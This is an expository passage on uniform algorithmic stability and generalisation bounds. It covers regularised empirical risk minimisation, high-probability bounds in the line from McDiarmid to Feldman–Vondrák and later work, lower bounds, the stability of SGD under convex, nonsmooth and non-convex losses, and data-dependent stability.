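A bound based on uniform stability relies on a limit to how much the learner's output can depend on any single training example, and it needs no prior. If that dependence is weak, the predictor's loss on a training example is close to what it would have been without that example in the training set. Stability arguments for particular learners, such as nearest-neighbour rules, date from the 1970s. Bousquet and Elisseeff turned these arguments into a general method in *Stability and Generalization* (2002) and applied it to regularised learners, including support vector machines.

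### The stability coefficient

Write $A(S)$ for the predictor that an algorithm $A$ returns on the sample $S$, and call two samples neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one example. The uniform stability coefficient of a deterministic algorithm is the smallest $\gamma$ for which

$$|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S'),z)|\le\gamma\quad\text{for all neighbours } S,S' \text{ and every example } z.$$

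For a randomised algorithm, the definition uses each loss's expectation over the algorithm's random choices. Some works, including *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), define stability by deleting an example instead of replacing it. A replacement is a deletion followed by an addition, so it changes the loss by at most twice as much as a deletion can, which is why published constants often differ by a factor of two.

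In the toy problem of guessing a number between 0 and 1, suppose the learner returns the sample mean. Replacing one example moves the mean by at most $1/n$, and the loss $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$ is 1-Lipschitz, so $\gamma\le1/n$. An algorithm that ignores its data has $\gamma=0$, while one that memorises its examples, with zero loss on those and the maximum loss $M$ on all others, has $\gamma=M$.

### Why stable learners generalise on average

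The proof swaps a training example for a fresh one. Draw one more example $z'$ from $D$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample $S$ with $z'$ in place of $z_i$. The average population risk is $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),z')$, because $z'$ played no part in training. The average empirical risk is the mean over $i$ of $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),z_i)$, where the learner has seen the example on which we test it. But $z_i$ and $z'$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging their names leaves the expectation unchanged:

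$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),z_i)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z').$$

Subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(A(S))-R_S(A(S))]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,\big[\ell(A(S),z')-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z')\big].$$

The two predictors on the right come from neighbouring samples and are evaluated on the same test example, so each term lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. The expected gap is therefore at most $\gamma$ in absolute value. Neither the number of available predictors nor the number of parameters appears in this bound.

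The identity is exact for every algorithm. The bound is loose only because the last step replaces the average effect of a swap with the largest possible effect. For the sample mean under the loss $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$, the true expected gap is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $z$. Since $\sigma^2\le1/4$ for numbers between 0 and 1, the bound $1/n$ is at least four times the true gap.

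### Regularised empirical risk minimisation

The standard example of a stable learner minimises the empirical risk plus a penalty. Let the losses be convex and $L$-Lipschitz in $w$, let $w$ range over a convex set inside a ball of radius $B$ around the origin, and let $w_S$ minimise

$$F_S(w)=R_S(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Take a neighbouring sample $S'$ with minimiser $w_{S'}$, and write $r=\|w_S-w_{S'}\|$. Because $F_S$ is $\mu$-strongly convex, it rises by at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}r^2$ between its minimiser and $w_{S'}$. In the same way, $F_{S'}$ rises by at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}r^2$ between $w_{S'}$ and $w_S$. Add the two inequalities. The penalty and the $n-1$ shared examples cancel, which leaves only the example $z_i$ and its replacement $z_i'$:

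$$\mu r^2\le\frac1n\big[\ell(w_{S'},z_i)-\ell(w_S,z_i)+\ell(w_S,z_i')-\ell(w_{S'},z_i')\big]\le\frac{2Lr}{n}.$$

So $r\le2L/(\mu n)$. By the Lipschitz property again, the loss on any example changes by at most $L$ times this distance, and

$$\gamma\le\frac{2L^2}{\mu n}.$$

Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, quote $4/(\mu n)$ for strongly convex losses with $L=1$. Only the constant differs. Using the strong convexity of just one of the two objectives gives the larger value.

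A strong penalty makes the learner stable but pulls it away from the predictor we want. Let $w^*$ have the lowest population risk in the set. On average, the population risk of $w_S$ exceeds its empirical risk by at most $\gamma$. The empirical risk is at most $F_S(w_S)$, which is at most $F_S(w^*)$ because $w_S$ is the minimiser. Averaging over samples,

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(w_S)\le R(w^*)+\frac{\mu B^2}{2}+\frac{2L^2}{\mu n}.$$

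The sum is smallest at $\mu=2L/(B\sqrt n)$, where the expected excess risk is at most $2LB/\sqrt n$. With $L=B=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, $\mu$ is 0.02, $\gamma$ is at most 0.01 and the expected excess risk is at most 0.02. If $\mu$ is a hundred times smaller, the limit on $\gamma$ is 1 and the bound is vacuous for losses between 0 and 1. With $\mu=1$ the limit falls to 0.0002, but the penalty may add up to 0.5 to the excess risk.

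The best rate any learner can guarantee for stochastic convex optimisation in general, with $n$ examples, is of order $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the number of dimensions. For the same problems in $d$ dimensions, Feldman and Vondrák cite a result that any bound based on uniform convergence is at least of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Such a bound therefore gives no useful guarantee when there are more dimensions than examples.

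The best choice of $\mu$ makes $\gamma$ about $1/\sqrt n$, much larger than the $1/n$ for the sample mean. Much of the later research is about whether a high-probability bound is still useful when $\gamma$ is this large.

### From the average sample to nearly every sample

Bousquet and Elisseeff used McDiarmid's inequality to get from the expected gap to a high-probability bound. Markov's inequality does not work here because the gap can be negative, so large positive gaps on some samples may cancel large negative ones on others. Under McDiarmid's inequality, if a function of $n$ independent variables changes by at most $c$ whenever one of them changes, it exceeds its mean by at least $s$ with probability at most $e^{-2s^2/(nc^2)}$.

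Apply this to the gap as a function of the sample. When we replace one example, the population risk changes by at most $\gamma$. In the empirical risk, the losses on the other $n-1$ examples also change by at most $\gamma$ each, and the remaining term changes by at most $M/n$. So $c=2\gamma+M/n$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R(A(S))\le R_S(A(S))+\gamma+\Big(2\gamma+\frac Mn\Big)\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

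If $\gamma=0$, this is the bound for a fixed predictor. If $\gamma=1/n$, the penalty is of order $1/\sqrt n$. But the inequality multiplies $\gamma$ by $\sqrt n$, so at $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=0.05$ the penalty is at least 2.4 for every $n$, which makes the bound vacuous for losses between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks with $n$ only if $\gamma$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$, so it does not shrink for the best-tuned regularised learner.

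### Removing the factor √n

Feldman and Vondrák made the first improvement in 2018. For losses between 0 and 1, they proved that the gap is at most

$$8\sqrt{\Big(2\gamma+\frac1n\Big)\ln\frac8\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their proof borrows a device from differential privacy, a theory of algorithms whose output reveals little about any one person's data. Imagine running the learner on about $1/\delta$ independent samples and picking the run with nearly the largest gap, by a randomised rule that itself hardly reacts to a change in one example. The learner and the selection rule are then stable together, so a version of the replace-one argument limits the gap of the selected run. If even the largest of so many gaps is small on average, a single gap is rarely large.

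A second paper, Feldman and Vondrák (2019), *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, reduced the dependence on $\gamma$ from a square root to nearly linear. With an unspecified constant $c$, the bound is

$$c\left(\gamma\ln n\,\ln\frac n\delta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

One step of the proof relates the gap on $n$ examples to the gap on a smaller set of $n'$. On the smaller set, the 2002 bound behaves like $\gamma\sqrt{n'}+1/\sqrt{n'}$, which has its smallest value, $2\sqrt\gamma$, at $n'=1/\gamma$. This step alone recovers the 2018 result. The proof then repeats the step about $\log n$ times, also trimming the range of the losses each time, and the repetition produces a factor of $\ln n$.

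Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, found a much shorter proof, which also explains where the 2002 argument is wasteful. Define

$$g_i=\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[R(A(S^{(i)}))-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z_i)\big].$$

This is the gap on example $i$ for a learner trained without it. By stability, the average of the $g_i$ differs from the true gap by at most $2\gamma$. Each $g_i$ has mean zero over $z_i$ when the other examples are fixed. Replacing another example $z_j$ changes $g_i$ by at most $2\gamma$.

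These facts make the $g_i$ nearly uncorrelated. In the product $g_ig_j$, subtract from $g_i$ its value with a fresh $z_j$, and from $g_j$ its value with a fresh $z_i$. The extra terms average to zero, so the expectation of the product stays the same, but each factor is now at most $2\gamma$ in size. Hence $|\mathbb{E}\,g_ig_j|\le4\gamma^2$, and the average of the $g_i$ has a mean square of at most $4\gamma^2+M^2/n$. Markov's inequality, applied to the square, gives with probability at least $1-\delta$

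$$|R(A(S))-R_S(A(S))|\le2\gamma+\sqrt{\frac{4\gamma^2+M^2/n}{\delta}}.$$

The 2002 argument does not use this near-independence. It would give the same bound if the parts of the $g_i$ that depend on the other examples were all the same random variable.

The weakness of the last bound is the factor $1/\sqrt\delta$. Someone who trains a thousand models and keeps the best must divide $\delta$ by a thousand, which makes the square root about 32 times larger. A bound in $\ln(1/\delta)$ would grow far less. To get one, Bousquet and colleagues bound the average of $|\text{gap}|^p$ for $p$ around $\ln(1/\delta)$ instead of $p=2$. They divide the sample into halves, quarters and so on down to single examples, and split each $g_i$ into one piece per level. Given the examples outside a block, the pieces inside it are independent and largely cancel. Each level then contributes about $\gamma\ln(1/\delta)$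 to the gap, and there are $\log_2n$ levels, so the total is of order

$$\gamma\,\ln n\,\ln\frac1\delta+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

They asked whether the factor $\ln n$ could be removed. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that it can. Their proof avoids the levels by first treating samples made of random signs, then extending the result to arbitrary examples.

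### The bounds in numbers

The table shows these bounds for losses between 0 and 1 and $\delta=0.05$. In both columns $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, as for the best-tuned regularised learner. A value of 1 or more is vacuous. The constants for the last two rows come from the papers' bounds on the $p$-th moment, with $p=\ln(1/\delta)$.

| Bound on the gap | $n=10{,}000$, $\gamma=0.01$ | $n=1{,}000{,}000$, $\gamma=0.001$ |
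|---|---|---|
| Fixed predictor ($\gamma=0$), for comparison | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| McDiarmid (Bousquet–Elisseeff) | 2.47 | 2.45 |
| Feldman–Vondrák 2018 | 2.56 | 0.81 |
| Mean square, as derived above | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Feldman–Vondrák 2019, if $c$ were 1 | 1.14 | 0.23 |
| Bousquet–Klochkov–Zhivotovskiy | 39 | 5.6 |
| Nguyen-Cung–Nguyen | 2.75 | 0.28 |

With 10,000 examples only the mean-square bound is of any use. The newer bounds are better in how they scale, but their constants are large. The logarithm-free bound multiplies $\gamma$ by about 270 at this $\delta$, and at $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ it becomes smaller than the mean-square bound only when $\delta$ is below about four in a million. (The original constants of Feldman and Vondrák for the mean square, $16\gamma^2+2/n$, lead to 0.19 in place of 0.12.)

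The theoretical gain is clearer for regularised empirical risk minimisation. The 2018 bound scales as $\sqrt\gamma$, or $1/\sqrt{\mu n}$. Balancing this against a penalty of order $\mu$ gives an excess risk of order $n^{-1/3}$. With $\mu=\ln n/\sqrt n$, the 2019 bound gives an excess risk of order $\ln(n/\delta)/\sqrt n$ with high probability, which is within a logarithmic factor of the minimax rate.

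If the losses themselves are $\mu$-strongly convex with a fixed $\mu$, the learner needs no penalty and its expected excess risk is of order $L^2/(\mu n)$. A bound on the gap cannot give this rate with high probability, because the sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$ remains even at $\gamma=0$. In *Algorithmic Stability I*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) work with the excess loss, whose variance shrinks as the excess risk does. They obtain a bound of $L^2\ln(1/\delta)/(\mu n)$, up to a constant, without assuming smoothness, which settles a question open since 2009.

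### How much better a bound could be

Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed a $\gamma$-stable learner whose gap is at least

$$\frac\gamma4+\frac{M}{32\sqrt n}$$

with probability at least 3/64. In their problem the inputs come in pairs with opposite labels, and there are so many pairs that a sample usually contains at most one example from each. The learner uses one prediction for both members of a pair and shifts it slightly towards the label it has seen. This lowers the loss on the training example and raises the loss on its unseen partner by the same amount. The empirical risk falls by an amount proportional to $\gamma$ while the population risk stays where it was. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which they add by making half of the examples costlier than the rest.

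That result leaves open whether the factor $\ln(1/\delta)$ multiplying $\gamma$ is necessary. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, showed that it is. The proof constructs a single learner whose gap, with probability at least $\delta$, reaches a constant fraction of $\gamma\ln(1/\delta)+M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, capped at $M$. This holds for every $\delta$ from a constant down to a value exponentially small in $n$. The learner is artificial and typically uses exponentially many features. But the theorem means that an analysis that uses only $\gamma$ and $M$ can improve the bound by at most a constant factor. A greater improvement for a particular algorithm requires using other facts about that algorithm.

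The constant factor between the lower and upper bounds is still large. At $n=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.01$, Liu and Lu's learner has a gap of at least 0.28 percentage points on about 5% of samples, while the best upper bound in the table is 12 points.

### What the learner has to satisfy

The coefficient $\gamma$ has to hold for every training set and every test example, including those that the distribution $D$ would never produce. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, consider this too restrictive in some situations. It also prevents us from establishing $\gamma$ by experiment, because retraining on a few neighbouring samples gives only a lower limit. A PAC-Bayesian bound, by contrast, uses quantities that we can compute or estimate from a single sample. An upper limit on $\gamma$ needs a proof, and the proof for regularised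 learners used a Lipschitz loss, convexity and exact minimisation. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that uniform stability may be too strong a condition for large non-convex models.

In the random-label experiment, the Inception network had a generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points. If that gap is typical of random labels, then by the replace-one argument the network's training procedure has $\gamma\ge0.9$ for the 0–1 loss, and the stability bound is nearly vacuous for the true labels too.

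A similar problem arises for any learner that always fits its training data perfectly, because its generalisation gap equals its population risk, which cannot be small for some distributions. Bousquet and colleagues suggest estimating the risk of such learners by the leave-one-out error, which is the average loss on each example when the learner is trained on all the others. They add that a useful result would still require proving that realistic algorithms of this kind are stable.

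### The 0–1 loss

The condition is not useful for deterministic classifiers under the 0–1 loss. The loss on an example is either 0 or 1, so $\gamma$ must also be 0 or 1. If $\gamma=0$, no swap changes a prediction. We can turn any sample into any other with $n$ swaps, so the algorithm must return the same classifier whatever the data, as Kutin and Niyogi (2002) point out in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*. Any deterministic algorithm whose classifier depends on the data therefore has $\gamma=1$.

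A learner could ignore the inputs and always predict the more common training label, $+1$ or $-1$. When the two labels are almost tied, replacing one training example can reverse the prediction, so $\gamma=1$ and the stability bound is vacuous. But the learner only chooses between two fixed predictors, so with 10,000 examples the union bound limits its generalisation gap to 1.4 percentage points at $\delta=0.05$.

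One remedy is to measure the stability of a classifier's real-valued score $f$ before thresholding it to get a label, as Bousquet and Elisseeff do. Here $f$ can be the average label, and swapping one example changes it by at most $2/n$. The hinge loss $\max(0,1-yf)$ is 1-Lipschitz in $f$, so $\gamma\le2/n$, and it is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so a bound on it also bounds the error rate. However, the hinge loss may be much larger than the error rate. If 60% of the labels are $+1$, then $f=0.2$ and the average hinge loss is 0.96, although the error rate is 0.40. A steeper loss, which falls from 1 to 0 as $yf$ rises from 0 to 0.2, averages 0.40, the same as the error rate, but the bound on $\gamma$ rises to $10/n$, and we must choose the slope before seeing the data.

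Randomisation is another remedy. The learner can predict $+1$ with probability equal to the share of $+1$ labels in the sample. A swap changes this probability by at most $1/n$, so the expected 0–1 loss has $\gamma\le1/n$, but in the same example the error rate rises from 0.40 to 0.48. Differentially private prediction uses the same principle. If replacing one example changes the probability of any prediction by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, then $\gamma\le e^\varepsilon-1$, which is about 0.01 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. With randomisation, the guarantee covers the loss averaged over the algorithm's random choices, so a statement about a single run needs a further argument.

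Kutin and Niyogi instead relax the definition to let the stability condition fail on a small fraction of samples, so a rare near-tie does not disqualify a learner.

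## How stable gradient descent is

The stability proof for regularised learners assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a strongly convex objective. SGD usually stops well short of a minimum, and the loss of a deep network may have many. Hardt and colleagues therefore analyse the updates instead of the solution. Their bounds on $\gamma$ depend on the number and size of the steps, so they apply wherever training stops.

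### Two runs on neighbouring samples

Suppose two samples $S$ and $S'$ differ in one example, and SGD runs on both from the same starting point, drawing the same position in the sample at each step. (The runs may share their random choices because $\gamma$ compares two expectations, each involving only one run.) Let $w_t$ and $w_t'$ be the weights of the two runs at step $t$, and $r_t=\|w_t-w_t'\|$. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, the final losses on any example differ by at most $Lr_T$, so it is enough to bound the average of $r_T$.

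With probability $1-1/n$, both runs draw the same example $z$. Write $g$ and $g'$ for the gradients of $\ell(\cdot,z)$ at $w_t$ and $w_t'$. Then

$$r_{t+1}^2=r_t^2-2\eta_t\langle g-g',\,w_t-w_t'\rangle+\eta_t^2\|g-g'\|^2.$$

For a convex, $\beta$-smooth loss, the inner product is at least $\|g-g'\|^2/\beta$, a standard inequality known as co-coercivity. Hence

$$r_{t+1}^2\le r_t^2-\eta_t\Big(\frac2\beta-\eta_t\Big)\|g-g'\|^2,$$

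and if $\eta_t\le2/\beta$, a step on a shared example never moves the runs further apart.

With probability $1/n$, the runs draw the example in which the samples differ. Each run then moves by at most $\eta_tL$, possibly in opposite directions, so the distance grows by at most $2\eta_tL$. On average, therefore, $\mathbb{E}\,r_{t+1}\le\mathbb{E}\,r_t+2L\eta_t/n$. Adding up the steps and multiplying by $L$ gives

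$$\gamma\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

Ten passes over $n=50{,}000$ examples take 500,000 steps. With $L=1$ and a constant step size of 0.1, the bound is 2, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. With a step size of 0.001, it is 0.02. In general, the bound for $K$ passes with a constant step size is $2L^2\eta K$, which doesn't depend on $n$, so more data tighten it only if the steps shrink too. A single pass with $\eta=1/\sqrt n$ gives $2/\sqrt n$, or 0.009 for $n=50{,}000$, which is the same order as for the best-tuned regularised learner. A run that barely changes the parameters is also stable, so whether a small $\gamma$ is useful depends on how far the same run lowers the empirical risk.

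Strong convexity removes the bound's dependence on the number of steps. If the loss is also $\mu$-strongly convex and $\eta\le1/\beta$, each step on a shared example multiplies the distance by at most $1-\eta\mu$, so the effect of earlier differences shrinks. Hardt and colleagues obtain $\gamma\le2L^2/(\mu n)$ for training of any length, which matches the limit for the exact minimiser. For example, in the problem of guessing a number under squared loss, every step multiplies the distance between the two guesses by $1-\eta$, and a step on the changed example also adds at most $\eta$. The average distance therefore never exceeds $1/n$, the limit for the sample mean.

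### Losses with corners

Under the absolute loss $|w-z|$, each step moves the guess by $\eta$ towards $z$. Suppose the two runs have almost the same guess, one just above $z$ and the other just below. After a step on this shared example, they have swapped sides and are nearly $2\eta$ apart. The argument for smooth losses fails here because the gradient jumps at $z$.

For a general convex loss, the inner product in the expansion of $r_{t+1}^2$ is still non-negative, and $\|g-g'\|$ is at most $2L$. The squared distance can therefore grow by $4L^2\eta^2$ at every step, including steps on shared examples. After $T$ such steps the distance is at most $2L\eta\sqrt T$. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, combine this with the effect of the changed example and obtain

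$$\gamma\le4L^2\Big(\eta\sqrt T+\frac{\eta T}{n}\Big).$$

With $L=1$, $\eta=0.001$ and ten passes over 50,000 examples, the bound is 2.9, compared with 0.02 for the smooth bound. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. The step size would have to be about 0.000007 to bring the bound back down to 0.02. Even a single pass with the usual $\eta=1/\sqrt n$ gives a bound above 4.

In one dimension the extra separation does not build up, because two guesses that swap sides end up at most $2\eta L$ apart. In many dimensions each new separation can be at right angles to the earlier ones, and Bassily and colleagues construct a problem in which this happens. The ordinary examples all have the loss $\max(0,x_1-\nu,\dots,x_D-\nu)$, which is flat near the starting point at the origin, so a run on these alone never moves. The changed example has a very gentle slope that pushes every coordinate slightly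 past $\nu$. From then on, each ordinary step moves one new coordinate by $\eta$, so after $s$ steps the run is about $\eta\sqrt s$ from the origin. The construction needs at least $\min(T, 1/\eta^2)$ dimensions. For runs of at least one pass, it shows that no analysis can remove the $\sqrt T$ term for all convex Lipschitz losses.

They also show that, with a constant step size, the distance between the runs stays within a bound of this form with probability at least $1 - e^{-n/2}$ over SGD's random choices. This lets them apply Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 theorem to a single run of SGD, though the resulting bound includes that theorem's logarithmic factors.

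### Without convexity

If the loss is not convex, the inner product can be negative, and a step on a shared example can move the runs further apart even when the loss is smooth. Smoothness still gives $\|g-g'\|\le\beta r_t$, so such a step multiplies the distance by at most $1+\beta\eta_t$. The product of these factors over many steps is at most $\exp(\beta\sum_t\eta_t)$. With $\beta=1$, a constant step size of 0.001 and 500,000 steps, this bound allows an early difference to grow by a factor of about $10^{217}$.

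To keep this factor polynomial in $T$, the sum of the step sizes may grow only like $\ln T$, which forces steps of order $1/t$. With $\eta_t=c/t$, the growth between step $t_0$ and step $T$ is at most about $(T/t_0)^{\beta c}$. Hardt and colleagues also use the fact that the two runs are identical until SGD draws the changed example. The chance of drawing it in the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$, and in that case they assume the worst, a difference of 1 for a loss between 0 and 1. Otherwise the runs start to separate only after step $t_0$, when the steps are already small. Together,

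$$\gamma\le\frac{t_0}{n}+\frac{2L^2}{\beta(n-1)}\Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c}.$$

With $q=\beta c$, the best choice of $t_0$ gives

$$\gamma\le\Big(1+\frac1q\Big)\frac{\big(2cL^2\,T^{q}\big)^{1/(1+q)}}{n-1}.$$

The table gives this bound for $n=50{,}000$ and $L=c=1$.

| Smoothness $\beta$ | 1 pass | 10 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
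| 5 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 3.6 | 29 |

The bound is useful for several passes only if $\beta c$ is small. Steps of size $1/t$ are already very short, and making $c$ small slows training further. Over ten passes, the first 1,000 steps make up more than half of the total step length, and by then SGD has drawn at most 2% of the images.

Full-batch gradient descent uses the changed example from the first step, so this argument does not apply to it. Hardt and colleagues could not prove a reasonable stability bound for it when the loss is non-convex.

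They also measured how fast two real runs separate by replacing one random training example, training networks on both samples with the same random seed, and recording the distance between the weights every 100 updates. The networks were image classifiers on three data sets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a recurrent language model. The distance grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth. On ImageNet, replacing an example at the beginning of each pass led to a much larger distance than replacing one at the end, which fits the argument about $t_0$. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. These results suggest that the factor $1+\beta\eta$ is very pessimistic for typical substitutions, but they cannot establish that $\gamma$ is small, because $\gamma$ depends on the worst pair of samples.

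Several standard training techniques reduce quantities in the bounds. Weight decay of strength $\mu$ replaces $\beta$ by $\beta-\mu$ in the growth factor. Gradient clipping caps $L$, and dropout, which sets a random part of each update to zero, shortens the steps. Hardt and colleagues see this as part of why these techniques work, though a smaller upper bound does not prove that the gap is smaller.

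### Longer steps for some networks

In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 and found that steps of order $1/\sqrt t$ led to faster training and higher accuracy than steps of order $1/t$. They also proved a stability bound that allows the longer steps for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c>0$ multiplies the output by $c^H$ for some fixed $H$. Networks built from linear layers and the common activation $\max(0,a)$, without bias terms, have this property.

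In two-class problems, the prediction is the sign of the output, so it depends only on the direction of the weight vector. The proof therefore concerns the direction $w_t/\|w_t\|$. A step of size $\eta_t$ on the weights acts on the direction like a step of size $\eta_t\|w_t\|^{H-2}$. If $H=3$ and the length of the weight vector shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, then steps of order $1/\sqrt t$ on the weights act like steps of order $1/t$ on the direction. So the older restriction still applies to the direction.

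Whether the bound shrinks with $n$ depends on the assumptions. The loss is $\max(0,-y\Phi)$ for a label $y=\pm1$ and network output $\Phi$, and smaller weights reduce it. The labels must be noisy, and the training loss, measured at weights of length one, must never fall below half of the lowest population loss. This excludes networks that fit noisy labels completely, as those in the random-label experiment did. Ma and colleagues consider the condition mild and show that a training loss below this level would imply a gap between training and population loss that does not vanish. The constants in their bound also limit the length of training, since even in the best case the bound shrinks with $n$ only if the number of passes grows more slowly than $n^{1/4}$, which is about 15 for 50,000 examples.

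Other analyses allow longer steps by assuming the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) bounds the difference between the gradients of the population risk and the empirical risk, instead of bounding the loss. The result covers gradient noise with infinite variance, provided that its $p$-th moment is finite for some $p$ between 1 and 2. The sampling term is then of order $n^{-(p-1)/p}$, which is $n^{-1/2}$ at $p=2$ but only $n^{-1/3}$ at $p=1.5$. A small population gradient means that the weights are close to a stationary point of the population risk, where the error rate may still be high.

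### The objection that γ ignores the data

Because $\gamma$ is a worst case over all samples, it is the same for true and random labels. Zhang and colleagues raised this objection against the analysis by Hardt and colleagues. Hardt and his co-author Recht later accepted it in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). They write that uniform stability cannot explain why large deep networks generalise, but that a weaker notion that is sensitive to the data might.

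A stability bound that ignores the data can be useless even for a convex problem with one parameter. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, study training in which the computer rounds every update to a multiple of some $\Delta$. In their example, each $z$ is 0 or 1 and the loss is $-Lzw$, so full-batch gradient descent moves $w$ by $\eta L$ times the share of ones in the sample. If $\eta L=\Delta$, the update rounds to $\Delta$ when more than half of the examples are ones, and to zero otherwise. With equally many zeros and ones, $w$ never moves, but changing a single 0 to a 1 makes it move by $\Delta$ at every step. After $T$ steps the two runs' losses on $z=1$ differ by $L\Delta T$, which does not shrink as $n$ grows.

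The average gap does shrink. It equals the average effect of a swap, by the replace-one identity, and a swap has an effect only when the other examples are balanced at the threshold. The probability of that is in general of order $1/\sqrt n$, and is about 0.4% if zeros and ones are equally likely and $n=50{,}000$. Shin and Park prove that the gap is at most $2\eta L^2T/\sqrt n$ whenever the examples take only two values.

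Rounded SGD is more stable because its runs differ only after it draws the changed example. For convex, Lipschitz and smooth losses, its $\gamma$ is of order $T/n$ with one parameter. With several parameters, $\gamma$ can reach order $T^2/n$ for runs of up to one pass, because rounding can push the runs apart even on examples they share. The model is idealised because it assumes exact gradients, and because much low-precision training keeps a high-precision copy of the weights.

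### Stability on average

One response is to average over samples instead of taking the worst. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, use a definition called on-average model stability. Let $S^{(i)}$ again be $S$ with a fresh draw from $D$ in place of $z_i$, and define

$$\varepsilon^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,\|A(S)-A(S^{(i)})\|^2.$$

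For a non-negative, $\beta$-smooth loss and any $\rho>0$, the average gap is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\,R_S(A(S))+\frac{\beta+\rho}{2}\,\varepsilon^2.$$

If the loss is also convex and SGD uses a constant step size of at most $1/(3\beta)$, then

$$\varepsilon^2\le\Big(2+\frac Tn\Big)\frac{8e\beta\eta^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,R_S(w_t),$$

where $e\approx2.718$. The training losses appear in place of the constant $L$ because a non-negative smooth loss satisfies $\|\nabla\ell\|^2\le2\beta\ell$. An example that the predictor already fits well has a small gradient, so replacing it with another such example hardly moves the weights.

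With $\beta=1$, $\eta=0.001$ and ten passes over 50,000 examples, the best $\rho$ limits the average gap to about 0.002 if the training loss averages 0.1 over the run and ends at 0.01. If the labels are so noisy that the loss stays at 1 throughout, the limit is about 0.07. With the same algorithm and settings, the bound is thus 30 times smaller on the easier data. Uniform stability cannot provide a bound that depends on the data in this way. However, the proof requires a convex and smooth loss, so it does not cover the networks in the random-label experiment, and the bound limits only the average gap. Ma and colleagues prove a related result for their homogeneous networks without the Lipschitz condition, but they keep the assumption that rules out fitting noisy labels completely.

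The choice of definition also matters for momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each update:

$$m_t=\theta m_{t-1}+\nabla\ell(w_t,z_{i_t}),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta m_t.$$

Hardt and colleagues suggested that momentum might speed up training but harm generalisation. Attia and Koren later constructed a convex, smooth and Lipschitz problem on which $\gamma$ grows exponentially with the number of steps of Nesterov's full-batch momentum method. By contrast, Lei and colleagues prove that momentum increases their bound on $\varepsilon$ for smooth convex losses by at most a factor of order $(1-\theta)^{-3/2}$, which is about 32 at $\theta=0.9$.

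Much of this factor comes from longer steps, since each gradient eventually moves the weights by $\eta/(1-\theta)$ times its size. If we make $\eta$ ten times smaller to compensate, the bound for ten passes is only 2.6 times that of plain SGD with the same training losses. The two results are compatible because the first is for full-batch training with momentum that increases over time, while the second is for SGD with constant momentum.

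For non-convex losses, a data-dependent analysis can replace the global constant $\beta$, which describes the sharpest curvature anywhere, with the curvature encountered during training. Chen and colleagues credit Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018) with bounds of this kind. Such a bound can differ between true and random labels if the loss has different curvature for each. But according to Ma and colleagues, it still requires step sizes of order $1/t$, so it does not cover ordinary training schedules.

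### Random labels take longer to fit

Hardt and colleagues suggested a different way their theory could apply to deep networks. They argue that a network will generalise if SGD can fit it in a reasonable number of steps. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, the same $\gamma$ applies to true and random labels, but the empirical risks can differ. If $\gamma$ is small, a run of that length may fit the true labels, but on average it cannot fit random ones, because their population risk is 90% on CIFAR-10. The theory would then distinguish the two cases without a data-dependent $\gamma$.

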